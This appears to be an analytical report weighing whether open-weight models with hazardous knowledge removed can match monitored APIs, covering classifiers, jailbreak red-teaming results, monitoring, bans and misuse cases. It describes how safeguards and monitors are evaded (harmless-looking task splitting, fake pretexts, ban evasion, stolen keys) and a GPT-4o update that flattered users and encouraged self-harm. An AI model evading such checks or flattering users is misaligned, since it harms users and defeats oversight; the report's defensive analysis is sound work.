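# Whether an open-weight model with hazardous knowledge removed can be as safe as a monitored API

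## What a provider controls through an API and gives up with the weights

A company that has trained a large language model can let other people use it in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the model's weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A person who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware with fairly standard software, without needing anyone's permission.

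A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers usually offers the model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. A customer's software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The API is monitored if the provider can also see, filter and stop this traffic. A provider that publishes the weights releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, though many people call these models "open source".

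The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. The most important change for this comparison comes when the weights become public. Until then, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer can still update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. The developer loses all of these options once the weights are public, and the release cannot be undone.

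*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that open release tends to carry greater risk than access through an API, where a provider can restrict users and install safety filters. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) listed five properties that set open models apart. Two are losses of control, since the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. The other three are wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally, which largely explain why people want open weights.

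A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Small teams can adapt one to a language that the large companies neglect. Some safety research, especially work on a model's internal computations, needs the weights themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that security teams can use open models for defence without depending on a few closed providers. Bengio and colleagues allow that such benefits may outweigh the extra risk for models too weak to be dangerous. They also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, which makes the harder case, a model strong enough to be dangerous, a practical one.

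### Safeguards around the model and inside it

After its initial training, a model has broad abilities and no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal training, a type of fine-tuning, the examples show the model declining harmful requests, or human raters reward it for declining. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can easily train it to comply again, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples.

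Knowledge removal is meant to eliminate the hazardous knowledge itself. A developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data or try to make a trained model "unlearn" the material. Either way, the developer has to decide what counts as hazardous, and much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both benign and harmful applications. Research on pathogens, for example, helps a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all of it would make the model much less useful for medicine.

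The controls fall into two groups. A system-level safeguard is a control around the model, such as a filter, a usage log or an account ban. A weight-level safeguard is a property of the weights, such as trained refusal or missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar distinction between defences built into a model and external "scaffolding" released with it, and notes that users can easily disable the scaffolding.

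| Control | Level | What it acts on | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | System | The text that goes into the model and comes out of it | No. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off |
| Usage monitoring | System | Patterns across a user's requests, often in stored logs | No. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
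| Account bans | System | A particular user's access | No. A downloaded copy needs no account |
| Identity checks | System | Who gets access in the first place | Hardly. A website can check people who download the model, but not those to whom they pass it on |
| Patching | Both | Faults in the classifiers or in the model | Only for users who choose to install the new version |
| Withdrawal | System | Whether anyone can use the model | No for existing copies. Closing the download page slows further spread |
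| Refusal training | Weight | The model's willingness to answer | It travels with the weights, but cheap fine-tuning can undo it |
| Missing knowledge | Weight | What the model is able to answer | It travels with the weights. How well it lasts depends on the method of removal and on what an attacker can put back |

Only the last two controls, refusal training and missing knowledge, remain in every copy of the weights, and refusal training is only weakly protective there. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on the knowledge it lacks, which is why the proposal to remove hazardous knowledge before release attracts so much interest.

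The system-level controls on a hosted model also strengthen one another, and a provider gives up this benefit when it releases the weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hosted assistant whose developer collects new jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty scheme, and uses them to retrain both the assistant and the classifiers. One user's successful attack can therefore lead to a fix for everyone. Identity checks make bans more effective, because a banned user cannot simply open another account with a new email address. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a physical government ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities. None of these controls is perfect, since classifiers miss some attacks and a provider can ban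 only the people it catches.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies.

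The contrast is a little less clean than it looks in the table. Some providers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a hosted model's safeguards. The provider can at least inspect the training data that customers upload. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can also add classifiers and ban users, just as the original developer would. These measures protect the company's own service but do little to stop a determined misuser, who can run the unguarded copy instead.

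Publishing the weights also lets attackers design jailbreaks with full information about the model, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* notes. Bengio and colleagues add that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so a release may make other companies' APIs easier to attack.

### Who can do what with a copy

A model's risk profile describes who can cause which harms with it, how likely and severe those harms are, and how all of this changes over time. Tse and colleagues stress that a change of setting can alter the profile even when the model's capabilities stay the same. Publishing the weights leaves them unchanged, but it is about as large a change of setting as there could be.

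The "who" matters a great deal, and Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users do not touch the weights. They run the model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tricks.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools for fine-tuning and model editing, including cheap methods such as LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone.
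- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to retrain the whole model and to build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the developer itself.

For a monitored API, it is reasonable to assess a safeguard separately against each kind of actor in this list. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the actors can share their work. If one professional team strips out the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users can download and run it without any special skill. A weight-level safeguard therefore protects against ordinary users only as well as it protects against the most capable actor willing to publish a modified model.

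This already happens with refusal training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If someone managed to restore a model's removed knowledge, the restored copy would be just as easy to share.

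People also share jailbreaks for hosted models, but a provider can patch a published jailbreak so that it stops working for everyone. A modified copy of an open-weight model keeps working for as long as someone has the file.

Several things limit how far one copy can spread. Hosting sites can take modified models down, which deters casual users. The largest models need expensive hardware, which is why Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is in tension with their description of ordinary users downloading and running an unsafe derivative, though both claims can be true of different models, and easy sharing is most plausible for smaller ones. It is also unclear whether the most capable actors would share anything, since a state weapons programme, for instance, has little reason to publish its work.

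A harmful project needs more than skill with models. Zhang describes threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and the time they are prepared to spend. Someone who can strip a model of its safeguards may not know how to work in a laboratory, and people who have laboratory skills but can't strip a model are at least as common. Shared copies of stripped models let this second group use them without removing the safeguards themselves. Zhang wants developers to write down which actors they have in mind before they test a model, and thinks this is most urgent for open-weight releases, which nobody can undo.

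A developer can test a hosted model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but Tse and colleagues argue that it has to test an open-weight model for the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. OpenAI largely accepted this for its own release. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. The company adversarially fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss-120b for biological and chemical risks and another for cyber risks. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own framework calls for stronger safeguards.

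### Two theses about the trade

The proposal to publish a model without its hazardous knowledge rests on the claim that removing the knowledge can make up for the controls the developer gives up. The reasoning, as Tse and colleagues put it, is that no downstream user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The UK AI Security Institute rates training data curation and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, but it also says that no current method offers hard guarantees.

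For an open-weight model to be as safe as a monitored API, removing hazardous knowledge must lower the risk about as far as hosted controls do for a model that still has the knowledge. Those controls are imperfect, but an open-weight model has none of them. A provider can also keep improving its controls after release, while a published model has to withstand every attack method invented later with only the defences it had when it was released.

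The Frontier Model Forum recommended in 2025 that developers combine data filtering with other safeguards, and reported that developers relied more heavily on measures applied after deployment. Its reason was that users can put dual-use knowledge back by fine-tuning the model or including the information in a prompt.

The more radical incomparability thesis is that nobody can assess whether the trade is a good one for high-hazard capabilities, such as giving real help to somebody trying to build a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the risk remaining after safeguards are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API. The developer also cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can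 show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

But Krueger's point also applies to hosted models. Zhang reports that in the same month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which it offers only as a hosted model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. People often rank uncertain risks, so a defender of the incomparability thesis has to show that the uncertainty here is too great for even a rough ranking. If that can be shown, the substitution thesis might still be true of the most dangerous capabilities, but no developer could know it before releasing the weights.

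## Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier here is a second model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that estimates how likely text is to be harmful. It works separately from refusal training, so it can block a harmful answer that the main model did not refuse to give. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added real-time monitoring and other protections to new models that year. The companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon.

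### One request, step by step

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of its classifiers, so its system is a convenient example. When a user asks a hosted model about a toxic chemical, the provider's servers first run the prompt through an input classifier. If the classifier's score is high enough, the user gets a refusal and the main model never starts. Otherwise the main model begins to answer, and another check runs as the text appears on the user's screen.

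*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that estimates, after every token (a word or a piece of one), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate crosses a set limit, the system stops the response. The provider cannot take back what the user has already read, so a late stop is a partial failure. During Anthropic's first large test, a fault in the deployment let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a jailbreak of the whole system.

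Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't have the question. A linear probe, which needs much less compute, first screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. For the exchanges passed on, the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe (0.55 against 0.45).

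When the system flags an exchange, the provider can block the answer or hand the conversation to a weaker model, which can still help a student with ordinary chemistry but is less useful to an attacker. The provider can also send the exchange to a larger model or a person for a slower review, and may close the accounts of users who are flagged repeatedly.

### Thresholds, false alarms and cost

A classifier produces a score, and the provider has to choose the score at which an answer is blocked. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Harmless questions vastly outnumber attacks, so even a small error rate matters. Suppose a provider handles ten million requests a day, of which a thousand are attempts at misuse, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It will block about 5,000 harmless requests a day. Even if it catches every attack, five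 out of six blocked requests will be harmless.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The resulting system raised refusals on Anthropic's own traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

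That system covered only chemical weapons. A version with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%, more than four times as high. The false alarms also affect some subjects more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. These filters therefore burden scientists most, and scientists would also lose most if a developer removed the knowledge altogether.

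Running a second model on every conversation also costs money. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of serving the model. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost of their final system to 3.5% of that of the earlier classifiers. If the earlier classifiers still added about a quarter to the cost of serving the model, the new ones would add a little under 1%.

### What attackers achieved against Anthropic's classifiers

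Both papers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The reasoning is that an untrained person needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of N steps in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete set is 0.6 to the power N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Assuming independence favors the defender, because an approach that works on one question will often work on similar ones. An attacker can also look for the missing steps in a library.

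For the 2025 test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through a bug-bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a full success. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six, so the classifiers did let some harmful information through.

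But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it. The 0.38% figure belongs to a later system, which the people who attacked the prototype never tested. Anthropic tested the later system automatically on thousands of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training. Under 5% succeeded, compared with 86% against refusal training alone. The 2025 paper therefore doesn't show a single system that both withstood determined attackers and was usable by customers.

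In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training with classifiers by replaying a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against different set-ups. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The rate was this low partly because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. For this kind of attack, nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers, which a developer cannot keep in place after publishing the weights.

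Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems, using eight target questions instead of ten. They counted an attack as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and as universal if it answered all eight.

| System | Model it guarded | Classifier cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Universal attacks found in the programme | Ordinary queries refused |
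|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The last row is the system meant for customers. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system silently on real traffic for a month. The paper compares this with the 0.38% from 2025, but its reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from comparing different set-ups. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

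The gain in robustness is plausible but is based on very few high-risk attacks. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four such attacks on average, but if attempts are independent, the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%. At the plain exchange classifier's failure rate, that chance is nearly 50%, so the final system's rate can't be statistically distinguished from it.

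According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than the zeros in the table, because a bounty programme measures what a few hundred motivated people achieve for the money on offer, and a state laboratory or a well-funded criminal group could spend much more.

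Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less. Still, someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model doesn't have to disguise anything to get past a classifier.

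### How much expert effort hosted models withstand

Anthropic wrote both of those papers about its own product. The most useful outside evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers tests of many companies' models. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required had changed a great deal. In two tests of biological misuse six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to break the other using a new attack. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer.

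Seven hours of an expert's time is a small obstacle for a professional team but a serious one for the untrained person these filters are mainly meant to stop. That figure is also the best case. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, put the effort at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated their defences on biology, where a mistake could do the most harm and filters block fewer legitimate uses.

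Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This supports the usual ranking, but the gap depends on the API. According to the Institute, experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as they broke the less well defended hosted models. More capable models were not reliably better defended, since scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much work a company does on its defences.

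The results from 2026 are just as uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four hosted models, under identical conditions, into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

Less than three weeks earlier, Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, had reported that the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for one of the two models that held. They appeared at least as severe as those that had led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Both findings can be right, because "held" means only that one group of testers did not get through. Government specialists may put in more effort than a fixed test allows,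 or OpenAI may have repaired the fault in between.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for newer models, using attacks that the company collects in public competitions. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 12 tries on the first model and 50 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards once still has much to do before having a working weapon. But because repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, a provider wants to notice users who keep trying, which a filter that scores each exchange separately will not do.

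Counting breaks also treats a trivial leak the same as a complete failure. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for software faults. It would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Until companies adopt such a scale, hours and dollars are probably the best common measures, although both depend heavily on the testers' patience.

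### Anthropic's pause on new releases

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei described the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

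This is strong evidence that monitored APIs are imperfect, since Anthropic had a commercial incentive to say the opposite and accepted delays to some launches. The statement doesn't quantify the shortfall, so it can't be compared directly with the red-teaming results. But it does limit what those results can prove, because Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a failure rate that is tolerable for that model may be far too high for one that could give an attacker much more help.

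The pause offers only limited support for open release. A company whose filters are too weak for a new model can hold the model back until they improve, but someone who publishes the same model with its knowledge intact has no filters to wait for. The pause supports knowledge removal only if removal works better than the filters Anthropic found inadequate.

### Guard models published with the weights

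A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open-weight model, as Meta has done with its Llama Guard series. The UK AI Security Institute thinks such guard models are worth having because they prevent accidental harm, stop some unsophisticated misuse and give other developers a safeguard to build into their products.

A school might run an open-weight model as a homework helper on its website, with software that sends every prompt and answer through the guard model. Pupils cannot remove the guard, just as Anthropic's customers cannot remove Anthropic's classifiers. In effect, the school is a small API provider, and the guard protects it from misuse by its users.

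A person who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the guard classifier, so the classifier should count for almost nothing in an estimate of what a determined misuser can do. The same is true of a linear probe, even though it reads the main model's internal activations. A developer could instead train the main model to do the classifier's job, but that would be refusal training, which is vulnerable to fine-tuning.

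Publishing a guard may even make hosted services that use the same guard slightly less safe, because attackers can practise against their own copy as often as they like without being monitored, then try what they have learned on those services. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of the paper to protect the system, but a developer who publishes the whole classifier can't withhold anything.

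### Context and trusted users

While a classifier is running, it can allow some uses of a piece of knowledge and block others, which removing the knowledge from the model cannot do. The "constitution" in the name of Anthropic's system is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Much of the underlying chemistry is the same. The classifier decides based on what the user is asking for and, in the 2026 design, on the answer read together with the question.

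Knowledge removal has to select material by topic, so a doctor planning for an outbreak loses the same dual-use material as a would-be attacker. The selection is also harder to change later. Anthropic can rewrite its list and retrain a fairly small classifier, while a developer who filtered too much or too little may have to retrain the main model.

A provider can also give different users different levels of access. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request and later opened it to the public. A provider could similarly give a vaccine laboratory looser filters than it gives everyone else. It would need identity checks to do so, because a classifier can't verify from the text of a conversation alone that the user really is a vaccine laboratory.

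The developer of an open-weight model could partly match the safety of a monitored API by publishing a version without the hazardous knowledge and hosting a complete version for vetted users. But the vetted users would then depend on a monitored API.

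## Monitoring, bans, patching and withdrawal

When a classifier blocks a request to a hosted model, the provider still has a record of the request and can link it to an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that began with such a block. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier stopped a user who wanted help with a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed to study changes that would make the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange on the subject, Anthropic investigated, partly because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

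Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide their location. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator had access again within days.

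The developer of an open-weight model could not have learned any of this, because the scientists would have run the model on their own machines. But the bans did less to stop the scientists than one might expect.

### From a log to a changed safeguard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "monitoring" as any measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial use. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. Watching for bioweapons requests belongs to security, while a model that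 starts flattering its users has a fault of function or of human interaction, and a company can be good at finding one kind of problem but poor at finding the other.

A provider's work against misuse starts with logs of prompts and answers, which it stores for a time along with account details such as email address, payment method and network connection. Software can then look for patterns that don't show in a single exchange. One customer used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence clients despite European trade controls. Anthropic notes that the requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers each looked mundane, but the customer also used the same account to write briefings on how to route the goods through a third country.

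People then review what the software has flagged. They often have to tell an attack from a security company's test of its client's defences, which can look much the same. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and credits both automated safeguards and human investigators with finding them. That is about 16 accounts a week, which a team can manage. If the number grew a hundredfold, human review would become the bottleneck. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling human oversight among the main barriers to monitoring.

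After a ban, the provider can share "indicators", such as the network addresses and web domains that an operation used, so that other companies can search their own records for them. It can also improve its safeguards. After Anthropic removed an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic, it built automated checks for the same pattern of behaviour. Anthropic had first learned of the operation from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside investigative group, rather than from its own monitoring.

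Stored logs also let a provider search past activity. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. A search of the logs can find what a real-time filter missed, although by then the user already has the answer.

A provider can ban users who misuse the model. If the problem is in the model itself, the provider can change its standing instructions, retrain it, go back to an earlier version or stop serving it.

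### Identity checks and trusted access

A provider can do some of this sorting before anyone sends a prompt by reserving looser filters for customers who have proved their identity and workplace. Anthropic argues that such trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its main evidence is two cases in which its classifier hardly intervened.

In one case, a researcher built an atlas of venom peptides to design new painkillers, but the atlas also covered molecules that could paralyse. In the other case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. It can't detect what an expert intends to do with a new molecule.

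An identity check can't fully settle that question either. It can confirm that somebody works at a real institute, but the institute may be part of a weapons programme, and the person may not know it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This is why the company wants trusted access to come with stored logs. The identity check limits who can ask sensitive questions, and the logs let the provider notice if one of those people starts asking strange ones.

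Criminals also try to steal trusted accounts. One Russian-speaking criminal operation made fake copies of other online services' identity-check pages. Victims completed the genuine check through the fake page, and the criminals took over the verified session. The same operation tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. Those failures are a good result for Anthropic's access controls, but the number of attempts shows how much effort criminals will put into getting past them.

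### What happened before the response

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

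Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. By then a handful of intrusions had succeeded, and the attackers had stolen data and apparently passed their access to other teams. Banning the accounts could not remove an intruder from a victim's network, but warning the victim might. Anthropic could give these warnings because it could see whom the group had attacked. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would not have known about the victims and so could not have warned them.

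Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it's unclear how long the group went unnoticed. The company later improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier, but the method still spread. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated adopt the method, helped by attack frameworks that anyone can download.

The influence operations that OpenAI reported on 8 October 2026 had longer to do harm. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The first article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before the announcement. OpenAI may have taken less time than that to ban the accounts, because the operators may not have used ChatGPT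 from the start and some bans may have come before the announcement.

The Russian operation ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have used one forged email address in May 2026, five months before OpenAI's announcement.

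OpenAI learned a great deal from these accounts, mainly because the Russians used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. The reports described the operation's aims and claimed successes, and OpenAI could check those claims. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. This finding is useful to editors and governments whether or not the bans keep the operators out.

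The bans may have done little to hinder the operators. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian accounts creating campaign material, and the company thought both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. People who lose access to ChatGPT can write their reports with another model or by hand.

OpenAI itself caused the harm when an update to GPT-4o led the model to flatter users and encourage self-harm. By its own account, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Automated tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

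ChatGPT's users therefore had the faulty model for four or five days. Withdrawing it could not undo what people had already done on its advice, but the exposure was far shorter than in the influence campaigns. The fault was visible to anyone who used the model, nobody was trying to hide it, and OpenAI still had the old version. The company found that it had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to stop future launches.

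Removing knowledge of pathogens or chemical weapons would have made no difference in any of these three cases. The hackers relied on coding ability and standard security tools, the propagandists needed ordinary writing, and the flattery came from training. A developer who removes such knowledge and then publishes the weights also gives up monitoring for these other harms, which the removal does not reduce.

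Biological misuse is a fairer test of the trade-off. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher had used an American server and an anonymous email address to avoid being identified. Monitoring was slow to detect this, but classifiers on the stronger models had blocked the high-risk work, so that work all took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weaker models. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help, with some study planning and data analysis. The company is judging its own product, but the case suggests that a filter can limit the damage until a slower control takes effect.

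### Ways around a ban

Within weeks of the bans, the operator of the chikungunya platform was developing it through consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI has also had banned users return. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) classes one influence operation, Stop News, as "recidivist". A ban does little more than inconvenience people who can make new accounts cheaply, and some organisations make thousands of them.

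The largest example in Anthropic's report concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. At its peak the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A busy programmer's coding agent might make that many requests, so limiting each account's requests would do little to stop the campaign.

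Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. An API key is a password that lets software use a customer's account, and companies sometimes leave keys exposed in their published code. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist switched among the keys so that the attacks blended in with the real owners' traffic, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets in a month. In such a case, the provider sees a trusted customer doing somewhat more than usual, and blocking the key also cuts off that customer.

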